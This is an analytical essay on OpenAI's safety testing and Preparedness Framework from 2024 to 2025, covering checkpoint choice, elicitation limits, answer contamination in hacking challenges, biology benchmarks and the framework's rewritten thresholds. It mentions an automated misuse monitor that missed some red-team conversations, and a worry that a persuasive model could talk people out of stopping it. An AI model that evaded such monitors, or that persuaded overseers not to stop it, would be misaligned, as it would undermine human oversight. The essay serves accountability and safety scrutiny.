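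Zvi Mowshowitz collected these posts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He objected that OpenAI had tested a substantially weaker model, labelled the results "o1" and published them alongside the real o1. He also saw no sign that OpenAI had tested o1 pro, a more expensive version that uses more computing power on each answer. When someone asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card, Roon answered that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards. Roon added that the Preparedness tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what they could do.

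That defence makes the choice of checkpoint harder to justify. Scores that are too low do little harm in advertising, but a company certifying a model as safe needs to know about abilities the model gained after the tests. For example, the finished model might solve a hacking challenge that an early checkpoint failed.

Mowshowitz overstated part of his case. He suggested that OpenAI had not mentioned that the results were out of date, but OpenAI had written that the tested model was "a near-final, post-mitigation model" and that exact scores might differ in the released version. He also called the cybersecurity results "completely obsolete", which would be true only if the tested and released versions differed greatly. "Near-final" suggests a small difference. Roon's posts suggest a larger one, but they were informal remarks from a pseudonymous account.

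OpenAI attributed o1's lower hacking scores largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, which gives some support to Roon, who described the same weakness in o1. Weaker instruction-following could matter a lot in a challenge that allows up to 60 rounds of tool use, because misreading an early instruction can ruin the whole attempt. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing scores for the released model. It did so for o1-preview's persuasion tests, where the December card replaced the near-final results from September with results from the version that users received.

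On the morning of 11 December, Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the full o1 or o1 pro. He had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of 13 December. Two days is a short time for a company to respond to a critic, but the people who ran the tests would have known the answer.

Mowshowitz did not claim that o1 was dangerous. He would not have been surprised if o1 deserved Medium in more categories, but a High would have surprised him. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model rated Low or Medium, so an error of one level in cybersecurity or autonomy would not have blocked o1's release. He was more worried that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a later model Medium when it deserved High.

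The later *o3-mini system card* was somewhat clearer about which versions OpenAI had tested. Its section on the scope of testing lists the checkpoints used, including one labelled near-final.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI's results were only a lower bound on risk, as the company had conceded. He wrote that "what you need, when determining whether a model is safe, is an upper bound". Testing the released model would not have solved this problem, because a model's failure on a test does not provide an upper bound if the testers did not bring out its full ability.

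METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, showed how large this problem could be. It gave o1 a series of multi-step computer tasks using a scaffold, software that lets a model use tools and act step by step. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an already public Anthropic model. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having it select among six options at each step. After that, o1 did better than Claude had with the simple scaffold, and about as well as people given two hours per task.

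Even after these changes, METR estimated that about 70% of o1's observed failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly. At that rate, if a model failed 50 tasks out of 100, 35 of the failures would be spurious. Turning half of those into successes by fixing the tools would raise the model's score from 50% to about 67%. The real gain could be smaller, because some spurious failures may be hard to fix and a model that uses its tools correctly can still get the task wrong. METR did not consider its result a good upper bound. METR also didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, information that might have helped fix some of the errors.

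Mowshowitz assumed that METR had tested the final o1, which would explain why its results looked more alarming than OpenAI's. But METR had also received an earlier checkpoint, so the version tested doesn't fully explain the contrast. Some of it may have come from METR's work on the scaffold or from differences in the tasks. Mowshowitz had suspected that OpenAI's cybersecurity and autonomy tests had the same weakness, and METR's experience makes this more plausible.

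Other outside testers had similar difficulties. US AISI and UK AISI found that the early version of o1 they tested had problems calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts and added ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher. METR had likewise been unable to "confidently upper-bound" the capabilities of o1-preview and o1-mini.

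No test can provide a strict upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody can try every prompt and every tool. OpenAI responded to this uncertainty by releasing models in stages and monitoring how people used them. This is a reasonable way to discover many kinds of misuse, but a poor way to find out whether a model can help cause a catastrophe, because the catastrophe might be the first clear evidence.

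A more practical approach is to give testers more help than an attacker is likely to have, then leave a margin for error. Testers can use a version that doesn't refuse, allow many attempts, or fine-tune the model by training it further on material related to the dangerous task. OpenAI included custom training among its methods in the December card, but in its tests of routine laboratory computer work, the only model it listed as fine-tuned was GPT-4o, an older model than o1.

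### Shorter tests and missing versions, April 2025

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing (reposted on Goldbach's blog as *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, 2025). Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told her it had become less thorough. Staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models, and some testers had less than a week for o3, which was about to be released. GPT-4's testers had six months before its 2023 launch, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months.

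OpenAI did not dispute that testing had become quicker, and credited more efficient methods, including automated tests. It said it had tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation can speed up a fixed set of questions, but it is less clear that it can replace METR's work on o1, in which testers studied the model's failures and changed the set-up in response.

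Criddle also quoted an unnamed former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who called it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. For o1, this is hard to reconcile with Roon's claim that the release was clearly better than the tested version. Both could be true if the later training improved how well o1 followed instructions but added no dangerous knowledge. But better instruction-following would probably also help a model carry out a long hacking task, and OpenAI published no comparison that would show whether it did for o1.

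Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the lack of tests on fine-tuned models. OpenAI had committed to building customised versions of its models to see how much someone could increase a dangerous ability. According to Criddle, it had done so only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model, and had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. Adler praised OpenAI for setting such a high standard but said that "if it is not following through on this commitment, the public deserves to know".

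In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler argued that companies underestimate the risks if they never test a version trained for a dangerous task. He wrote that only OpenAI had promised such tests, and that its public reports didn't make clear whether it was running them. But the tests require outside experts, special data sets, engineers and computing power, according to people familiar with them, and OpenAI said there was no agreed method for them. A fine-tuned version might also exaggerate the danger, because someone who can only chat with o1 cannot retrain it. However, a company that wants to rule out a capability needs an estimate that errs on the high side.

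Days later OpenAI published its rewritten framework. Fortune (2025) reported Adler's complaint that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". On the same day, 16 April, Adler published a proposal for a minimum testing period for the most advanced models, so that a company would not fall behind its competitors by spending more time on safety.

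OpenAI also released o3 that day. METR said it had tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had used only simple scaffolds and expected higher scores with more effort. Its earlier tests of o1 had shown that a better scaffold could make a large difference.

More time just before launch is one remedy. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommended another, putting more emphasis on earlier testing and better forecasts of what models will be able to do, because a powerful model can also cause harm while its developer is building it or using it internally. On this view, testing an early checkpoint is fine, but the developer still needs to check whether later training has made the model more dangerous.

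Both problems continued after o1. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that outside testers sometimes had days instead of weeks, and that usage limits kept them from running large evaluations before release. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card named the tested models only by general labels such as "gpt-5-thinking". Developers can choose among dated versions of GPT-5, but OpenAI did not say in the card which one produced the safety results.

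## Ratings that rose and a framework rewritten, January to April 2025

OpenAI raised two of its ratings in early 2025, which makes it possible to check the complaint that outsiders could not tell what would change a rating. In a system card dated 31 January, OpenAI (2025) raised the model autonomy rating from Low to Medium for o3-mini, a small, fast reasoning model. The *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), dated 25 February, reported an increase in the cybersecurity rating from Low to Medium for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that uses an early version of o3 to search the web and write reports.

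| Category | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research | Test credited with the rise | Score needed for Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Medium | Hacking challenges | Not stated |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | Medium | SWE-bench Verified | Not stated |
| CBRN | Medium | Medium | Medium | No rise | Not applicable |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium | No rise | Not applicable |

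The critics were therefore partly right. Test results did change ratings, and OpenAI named the tests, but it published neither of the scores a model had to reach.

### One coding test and two sets of tools

SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of a real software project and a description of a fault to fix. o3-mini fixed 61% of the faults and o1 fixed 48%. OpenAI wrote that o3-mini's results showed it could "competently execute well-specified coding tasks", and that this raised its rating to Medium.

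These scores came from different set-ups. OpenAI got the 61% score by testing a checkpoint slightly different from the released model, using in-house software that let the model edit files and debug them repeatedly. The launch version of o3-mini scored 39% with the older software that OpenAI had used for o1. On the closest comparison available, o3-mini did worse than o1, even though o3-mini was rated Medium and o1 was rated Low.

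OpenAI was right to count the higher score, but the result casts some doubt on o1's Low rating. OpenAI published no score for o1 with the new software. If the software had helped o1 as much as it seems to have helped o3-mini, o1 would have scored about 70%.

The other autonomy tests gave little reason for a higher rating. o3-mini scored 0% at reproducing pull requests (code changes) made by OpenAI staff. OpenAI suspected that the model had failed to call its tools correctly. In data-science competitions, o3-mini trailed o1-preview by more than 10 percentage points when each had ten attempts. But it did well on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, scoring 92%.

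OpenAI said o3-mini was not High for autonomy because it "still performs poorly" on tests of real-world machine-learning research. It used the same sentence for deep research a month later, although deep research had beaten o1 by 30 points on one of those tests, reproducing pull requests, where o3-mini had scored zero. The sentence still had some support, since deep research scored only 11% in the data-science competitions. But the pull-request test is close to the 2023 definition of High autonomy, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The example in that definition is an OpenAI pull request that trains a new model. OpenAI did not say how many pull requests a model would have to reproduce before it no longer counted as performing poorly.

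### Hacking challenges and answers found online

Without web access, deep research solved 55% of the college-level hacking challenges. o3-mini and o1-preview, both rated Low, had solved 21% and 25%. OpenAI wrote that deep research had met "our medium indicator threshold", so a numerical threshold evidently existed. If OpenAI based the threshold on the college challenges alone, it was above 25% and no higher than 55%. OpenAI may instead have used the professional challenges or some combination.

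OpenAI said it compared these scores with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework", but the 2023 framework contains no success rate for hacking challenges.

With web access, deep research solved 91% of the college challenges and 70% of the professional ones, which OpenAI reported was still below its threshold for High. Part of the improvement came from what OpenAI calls contamination, where a model finds the answer instead of working it out. The challenges were public, and in many attempts the model found crucial steps, or the hidden text itself, in solutions people had posted. A hacker attacking a new target would not have a posted solution to copy.

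Contamination can be hard to identify. A model may come across part of a solution without looking for one. It may also look for a solution and find only an account of a different challenge, but OpenAI did not count this second case as contamination. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions, the single-attempt success rate on the college challenges fell from 56.8% to 39%. After this correction, the difference between the scores with and without browsing was within the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing had raised the scores mainly through contamination.

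The correction may go too far, because the model might have solved some of those challenges without the hints. It does not affect the Medium rating, which deep research had reached without web access. When OpenAI compared the model with the High threshold, it also included the contaminated attempts. Any error from including them would have overstated the model's danger, which is safer than understating it.

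Browsing improved deep research's score on a set of virology questions whose answers nobody had published. OpenAI counted the improvement as real ability because the model had found useful information online, not the answers. Web search can therefore add to biological risk, since someone planning an attack would benefit from the same skill. On three published biology tests, browsing changed the score by only one to three points, so contamination from answers online probably had little effect there. For later tests, OpenAI planned to block websites that contained answers and to write more questions that it would never publish.

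OpenAI also explained why it was not more worried about a Medium rating in cybersecurity. A contestant in a hacking challenge has one well-defined task and knows that a weakness exists, whereas a real attacker may have to find several weaknesses, combine them and avoid detection. OpenAI planned to build a realistic network for testing complete attacks.

### "On the cusp" in biology

OpenAI kept deep research's biology rating at Medium but changed what it said about novices. In 2024 it had claimed that its models "cannot replace" laboratory skills. The o3-mini card changed this to "cannot yet replace", and OpenAI dropped the claim in February. Instead, it wrote that several of its tests "indicate our models are on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would qualify them for a High rating. It expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future",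 and it rated ChatGPT agent High in July.

OpenAI did not specify which tests it meant. These are the main results with some form of human comparison:

| Test | Deep research's best result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 62% | Above the human average, which OpenAI did not give |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers | Above 38.4% | Experts 38.4% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 28% | Median scientist 42%, consensus 54% |
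| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 72% | 80th percentile of experts 63%, consensus 80% |
| Design of novel threats, 31 scenarios | None rated High or Critical | Biosecurity experts judged the answers directly |

No single result explains the new warning. o1 had scored 59% on the virology questions, only three points lower. On BioLP-Bench, o1-preview had scored about two points below the experts, and the newer models scored above them. On the tacit knowledge questions, even GPT-4o, rated Low, had beaten the experts' 63%. Deep research still scored well below the median scientist on ProtocolQA, which counted against a High rating.

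The long written questions about biological threats may have mattered more. A version of deep research without safety training scored above 20% on each of the five stages of creating a threat, and OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation, the point at which it can no longer distinguish between stronger models. That description is strange because the scores could be as low as 21%. OpenAI had also singled out 20% in the o3-mini card, reporting that the model either passed that mark or doubled GPT-4o's score on four stages. These numbers look like indicator thresholds, but OpenAI did not say that they were.

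OpenAI also consulted experts who had seen the results and used the model briefly. They thought the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. This doesn't settle whether the model qualified as High, since a novice can get meaningful help without being fully enabled.

The warning was therefore mostly a forecast, based on rising scores across several tests. It was less precise than the forecast Righetti had asked for, since OpenAI gave neither a probability nor a date. But OpenAI did tell readers that the rating would probably change soon and that it was intensifying its work on safeguards. That was more useful than simply repeating that models could not help non-experts.

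### The framework of April 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that it was refining its risk thresholds. It published the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April, a day before it released o3.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the rewrite. It said its models until then had been safe to deploy even without safeguards because they were not capable enough to pose severe risks. Stronger models would need reliable safeguards, which would take more planning. OpenAI was also releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it also cited lessons from its own testing and from outside experts.

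The new framework tracks three categories, each with a High and a Critical threshold. A model now reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of risk.

| Tracked category | What makes a model High |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | It gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats |
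| Cybersecurity | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| AI self-improvement | Its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |

"Counterfactual" here means beyond what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. The early date prevents a company from arguing that a new model adds little to last year's chatbot. In 2023, helping an expert develop a novel threat had also been enough for High. It now appears only under Critical, and only for highly dangerous threats. Mowshowitz thought the biology definitions had improved. He was less happy with the 2024 baseline for self-improvement, because the models of the day would already have been very close to High against a 2021 baseline.

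OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. A tracked risk now has to meet five criteria, including that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI said persuasion did not fit them. It planned to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In February it had already said that deep research was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion and that it was reconsidering how to assess the risk.

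Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a "critical risk". The phrase did not refer to the Critical level, which OpenAI had not given any of these models for persuasion. Mowshowitz objected that a very persuasive model could convince people not to stop it, so the harm might be impossible to remedy after all. His argument is stronger for a future model than for those OpenAI had tested, but the framework is supposed to prepare for future models.

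OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is hard to reconcile with the deep research card, where OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards partly because the model was Medium in all four categories. Mowshowitz accepted that the two levels did not affect what OpenAI could release, but regretted losing a scale that helped people compare models. Their removal also makes ratings harder to check, because both rises in early 2025 were from Low to Medium, and under the new system OpenAI would have reported all three models as simply below High.

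The new division between capabilities and safeguards is easier to defend. OpenAI now describes what a model can do in a Capabilities Report, which replaces the Scorecard, and describes its protections in a Safeguards Report. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI had measured safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed. In the deep research card, for example, the protected model scored 0% on the practical stages of the long biology questions because it refused to answer. That score shows that the model refuses when asked directly, but not what happens when someone tries hard to get around the refusal.

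### Thresholds set in advance but not published

The new framework goes further than the old one in addressing the critics' main complaint. OpenAI's automated tests now have "indicative thresholds", which it defines as levels of performance "that we have pre-determined" to indicate that a model may have reached High or Critical. This commits OpenAI to setting the thresholds before it sees the results. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group "may conclude" that it is not High. This has the form of a rule-out criterion, although the group is free to conclude otherwise.

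But OpenAI did not commit to publishing the thresholds. For major releases, it promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the capability tests in each category and its reasons for deployment, though it may summarise or redact these. It could meet these commitments without revealing any thresholds. Employees can request a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, but the framework does not promise them the thresholds either.

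The group also has considerable discretion. Its decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts, but the text does not require one when a model passes an indicative threshold. Some results do call for judgment, and nobody should have applied the contaminated hacking scores mechanically. But OpenAI could have published the thresholds and still corrected for the contamination, and readers could then have seen whether the correction changed the outcome.

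The framework is similarly vague about uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI says it will test models with the best available tools and almost no refusals, but still treat the results as a lower bound. It promises to "incorporate this uncertainty" into its assessments but does not specify a margin. If a model scores two points below a threshold, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would treat it as safely below High.

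Mowshowitz complained that the framework gives no details of the tests, which made it hard to know how far to trust them. He acknowledged that the tests would change and that OpenAI would not want to commit to specific ones in the document. He suggested that OpenAI state the assumptions behind each rating, such as that users cannot fine-tune the model, and test again if an assumption no longer holds. He also called the framework a "trust us" document, because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions and can rewrite the rules.

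Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the High threshold for cybersecurity "sounds pretty vague" and requires automation, even though a model might greatly increase what human hackers can do before it automates their work. It also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse were working.

In September 2025, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) published the most systematic reading of the framework, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance analysis, a method for working out which actions an object makes possible, easy or unavoidable. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. They asked whether each clause of the framework demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action by OpenAI's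 leadership, its board or the Safety Advisory Group.

They found that the framework requests tests in only three of 24 categories of AI risk and requires them in none. They read the clause on indicative thresholds as asking the group to recommend safeguards for models rated High or Critical, but discouraging it from doing so for a model that would once have been rated Medium. They also found that the framework allows the chief executive to reject the group's advice or decide without it, and that the only thing it denies the group is the power to block such a decision.

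The analysis is useful on who can overrule whom, but its main finding, that the framework requires nothing, is less informative than it sounds. Coggins and colleagues based that finding partly on the framework being "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and almost any voluntary policy would fail that test. Some of the features they criticised were already in the 2023 framework, which let OpenAI release models rated Medium and let its leadership act without the advisory group. They acknowledged that they studied only the 2025 version, so they could not show whether the rewrite weakened OpenAI's commitments.

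OpenAI has since written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, so some of its risk policy is no longer voluntary. The new document overlaps in some areas with the Preparedness Framework, which remains in place.

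## Why o3 was rated below High, and the objections

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the first under the new framework, reported that the Safety Advisory Group had placed both models below High in all three tracked categories.

| Category | OpenAI's reason for a rating below High |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | No direct reason. The models can help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices |
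| Cybersecurity | The models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional hacking challenges, and could not complete attacks on simulated networks without partial solution code |
| AI self-improvement | The models "perform poorly" on realistic or open-ended tasks |

OpenAI did not state for any category what result would have meant High.

OpenAI did address one complaint about o1. For o3, it tested earlier checkpoints and helpful-only versions, then ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates, the versions it was about to release. It still described the results as a lower bound.

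Because the models were below High, OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report, but it added protections in biology anyway. The main one was an automated monitor that could block dangerous answers. Testers had spent about a thousand hours trying to get unsafe answers and had flagged 309 conversations. When OpenAI simulated the monitor on these conversations, the monitor missed four. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not include attackers who change their approach after being blocked. The monitor made a mistaken rating less dangerous, though readers had less information about the safeguards than a full report would have provided.

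### The four biology tests

OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3, compared with six for deep research. It left out BioLP-Bench, on which every model since o3-mini had beaten the experts. It also left out direct judgements by biosecurity experts, which it had included for o1. None of the four tests covered chemical weapons. OpenAI said it used biology tests as the indicators for the whole category because biological threats could be more severe.

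| Test | Human comparison | o3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | None given | Helpful-only version above 20% on all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | Average 40% | Above the average |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions with written answers | Median scientist 42%, consensus 54% | Helpful-only version with web access reached the median, other versions did not, and none reached the consensus |
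| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80th percentile of experts 63%, consensus 80% | Above the 80th percentile, but not above the consensus |

Results on the long written questions gave little support for rating o3 below High. OpenAI wrote that the test was "reaching saturation" and that the helpful-only models seemed able to synthesize information on all five stages of creating a threat. The launch candidates refused every question about operational planning, so only the helpful-only scores are evidence of what o3 knew.

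The virology test was no more useful, because every model in the comparison beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, which scored about 41%, judging by the gap OpenAI reported between it and deep research. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low in biology, so beating this average evidently was not enough for a High rating. OpenAI also did not say who the human participants were. Their average would be a much stronger comparison if they were practising virologists than if they were students.

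In December, ProtocolQA was OpenAI's best evidence against a High rating, since every model scored below the median scientist. In February, deep research, which used an early version of o3, scored 28%. Two months later, the helpful-only o3 with web access scored at least 42%. OpenAI warned that online discussion of the questions might have helped the model, even if it could not find the answers themselves. Even so, an increase of at least 14 points deserved an explanation, and OpenAI did not say how it affected the decision.

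The tacit knowledge questions don't have that problem because nobody had published them. Web access raised the launch version's score by 7 points, presumably because the model found useful background information. But OpenAI had changed the human comparison since the o1 card. In December it gave the median expert's score (57%) and the experts' consensus (80%). For o3 it kept the consensus but replaced the median with the 80th percentile (63%), as it had for deep research.

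The change made the lower of the two comparisons harder to beat, but o3 still beat it. If the figures describe the same group of experts, o3 outscored at least four in five of them but not their combined answers.

### Did o3 match the experts?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, made the most direct objection to the biology rating in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of helping novices. He objected that the company did not say how it had reached this conclusion or "what results would change its mind".

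He also wrote that OpenAI "matches or substantially outperforms the expert human baseline" on the three tests other than the long written questions. He concluded that the results seem to suggest that o3 has dangerous biological capabilities, and "certainly don't seem to rule it out".

Whether the claim about the scores is right depends on the choice of baseline and the version of o3:

- The helpful-only o3 with web access matched or beat the lower human score on all three tests.
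- The launch version beat the lower human score on two of the three, because it fell short of the median scientist on ProtocolQA.
- No version beat the consensus on either of the two tests for which OpenAI gave one.

Stein-Perlman's claim is therefore correct for the strongest version and the lower baselines, though he did not mention the consensus scores. "Substantially" is also doubtful for ProtocolQA, where OpenAI reported only that one version scored at or above the median.

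There is a good argument for using the lower baselines. The High threshold concerns help for novices, and a novice who could consult one ordinary specialist at any hour would probably get meaningful help. The model would not need to match a panel of specialists who pool their answers. The helpful-only version is also the right one for judging capability. On this view, the tests could no longer rule out that o3 met the definition of High.

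But it doesn't follow that o3 did meet it. A specialist can also watch a novice work and notice a mistake the novice wouldn't think to mention, and none of the four tests measures that ability. The large trial of novices that began two months after o3's release found no significant advantage from AI on laboratory tasks. Stein-Perlman was justified in writing that the results did not rule out dangerous capabilities. But his suggestion that o3 had them assumes that written tests predict practical help, which is the assumption most in doubt.

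Stein-Perlman's complaint about the missing explanation does not depend on any baseline. OpenAI could hardly say that its models were on the cusp of a threshold without some idea of which results would put them over it. It might have been unable to reduce that idea to a single number, since the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence together, but it could still have written a paragraph on why o3's scores fell short and which of them came closest to changing the rating. He thought this kind of explanation "should be easy", unlike better elicitation, which he accepted would take more resources.

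Stein-Perlman found similar gaps at other companies. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the scores with human performance. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant. OpenAI's reporting was better than that of some competitors because it included human comparisons, which made it possible to check his claim.

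Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, raises a more general problem with this kind of evidence in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It found that about half of OpenAI's biological risk evaluations were benchmarks, meaning sets of questions that a computer can grade. Only benchmarks allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. But models soon reach the top of the scale, and it is unclear how much risk a high score implies. This makes it harder to set a threshold, because a score that seems alarming when a company writes its policy may seem ordinary a year later. A company could still publish the threshold and explain any later change.

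### Hacking challenges

OpenAI made a more explicit case in cybersecurity. As before, it allowed 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, but it reported only the results without web access.

| Model | High school | College | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| Deep research, no web access | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| Deep research, with web access | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| o4-mini, no web access | 80% | 55% | 41% |
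| o3, no web access | 89% | 68% | 59% |

The scores for o1 come from a slightly older set of challenges, but OpenAI had changed less than a tenth of the set, too little to explain the rise from 13% to 59%. OpenAI attributed the rise to better use of tools and the ability to keep working through longer attempts.

OpenAI concluded that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at the professional challenges, without saying how much success would be sufficient. It wrote, as it had for deep research, that it compares the scores with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework". But the new framework defines High in words, and Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests. OpenAI does not appear to have published the cutoff that o3's 59% had to stay below.

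The deep research results are some evidence of where the threshold for High was, because OpenAI had reported in February that 70% on the professional challenges was not enough. If the threshold was a score on those challenges and OpenAI had not lowered it since, o3 was clearly below it. But OpenAI had just rewritten the definition of High and did not say whether the threshold had changed too. A threshold above 70% would also leave the test little room to distinguish a worrying model from a very worrying one.

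Stein-Perlman cited the 70% score as a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion and wrote that deep research had achieved it without using the internet. The text of OpenAI's card lists 70% for the released version with web access and 47% without. He may have meant the version without safety training, whose settings and tools OpenAI had adjusted to improve its offline results, but the text doesn't include a score for that version.

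The distinction matters because the released version had found hints and answers online. When OpenAI removed the affected attempts, its success rate on single attempts at the professional challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. The 70% score is therefore weak evidence of dangerous ability. Stein-Perlman could have made the same objection using o3's own 59%, achieved offline, because OpenAI had not said what performance would indicate danger.

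### Two simulated networks

OpenAI also introduced a test it had promised in February, in which a model has to carry out a complete attack on a realistic simulated network. In one of the two scenarios, the model starts with access to one machine in a small online shop's network and has to reach sensitive data stored elsewhere. The other scenario, which OpenAI deliberately made easier, has only two machines.

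OpenAI ran each scenario with three levels of help: only the goal and basic access, a rough plan as well, or part of the solution code. No model completed either scenario with just the goal or the plan. With the partial code, o3 and o4-mini completed both with fairly high accuracy, and o1 and o3-mini could complete the easier one.

Neither model had completed a scenario without being given code, and OpenAI wrote that "we thus do not consider them as posing a high autonomous operations risk". This is the closest the card comes to a rule-out criterion, because it explicitly bases the judgement on a specific test result.

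The test also does well on the two conditions Righetti had set for ruling out a capability. The attacks used known methods against known kinds of weakness, so they were easier than breaking into a well-defended organisation, and o3 failed to complete them. o4-mini's failure was less clear. Without help, it reached every milestone OpenAI measured in the easier scenario and stopped just short of the final step.

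This criterion has several weaknesses, though. OpenAI stated it in the same document as the results, so readers cannot know whether it had decided beforehand that failure would count this way. It also did not say how success would affect the rating. OpenAI might have rated a model High for completing the easier scenario, or it might have decided that the scenario was too simple to matter. It expected later models to do better on both scenarios and had already begun building harder tests.

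The small number of attempts also limits the conclusion. OpenAI ran the online shop scenario 30 times at each level of help. By a standard statistical estimate, a model that fails all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. For the easier scenario, a model that fails all 16 attempts could have a rate of about 17%. An attacker with enough time could make many more attempts, although each failure against a real target would risk alerting the defenders.

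Poor elicitation could also explain a complete failure. Stein-Perlman gave the example of Meta, which had concluded from low scores on its own tests that its models were unlikely to be dangerous in cybersecurity. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, one score rose from 5% to 100%. He thought Meta's models did not have dangerous abilities, but that its argument for this was wrong. OpenAI's set-up was much better, with standard hacking tools and many attempts, but its results were still a lower bound on what the model could do.

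The criterion also covers only attacks that the model carries out by itself. A model that cannot complete an attack alone might still save a human hacker a lot of time. OpenAI had an outside assessment of this risk from Pattern Labs, a company that studies the security risks of advanced AI.

| Pattern Labs' challenges | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, average success rate | 51% | 51% |
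| Simulated network attacks, average success rate | 29% | 25% |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses, average success rate | 29% | 34% |
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Pattern Labs found that o3 sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and abandoned a strategy that was working. It concluded that o3 would give "only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". This is the card's most useful statement on cybersecurity because it addresses how much the model would help a person. The model failed all four hard challenges, which supports the conclusion, though four is a small number.

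Readers had to rely on OpenAI for this account. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it publishes excerpts from outside assessors' reports, or text agreed with them, and has "the final say" on what goes into its system cards (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). There is no sign that it misrepresented Pattern Labs. But OpenAI had given the US and UK governments' AI institutes early access to test the models' cyber and biological capabilities, and it did not report their findings in the card.

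### AI self-improvement and METR's tests

OpenAI had reason to think o3 was well short of High in self-improvement, a rating that requires a model to be about as useful as a very good mid-career research engineer. But OpenAI's own tests gave mixed results, according to the web version of its system card.

The models did very well on short tasks. They answered coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews almost perfectly. The helpful-only o3 fixed 71% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61% for o3-mini using the same kind of in-house tools. Results on longer tasks varied. o3 reproduced 44% of a set of code changes by OpenAI staff, a test on which o3-mini had scored zero. On PaperBench, where a model must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, o3 scored 18%, o1 23% and o4-mini 24%.

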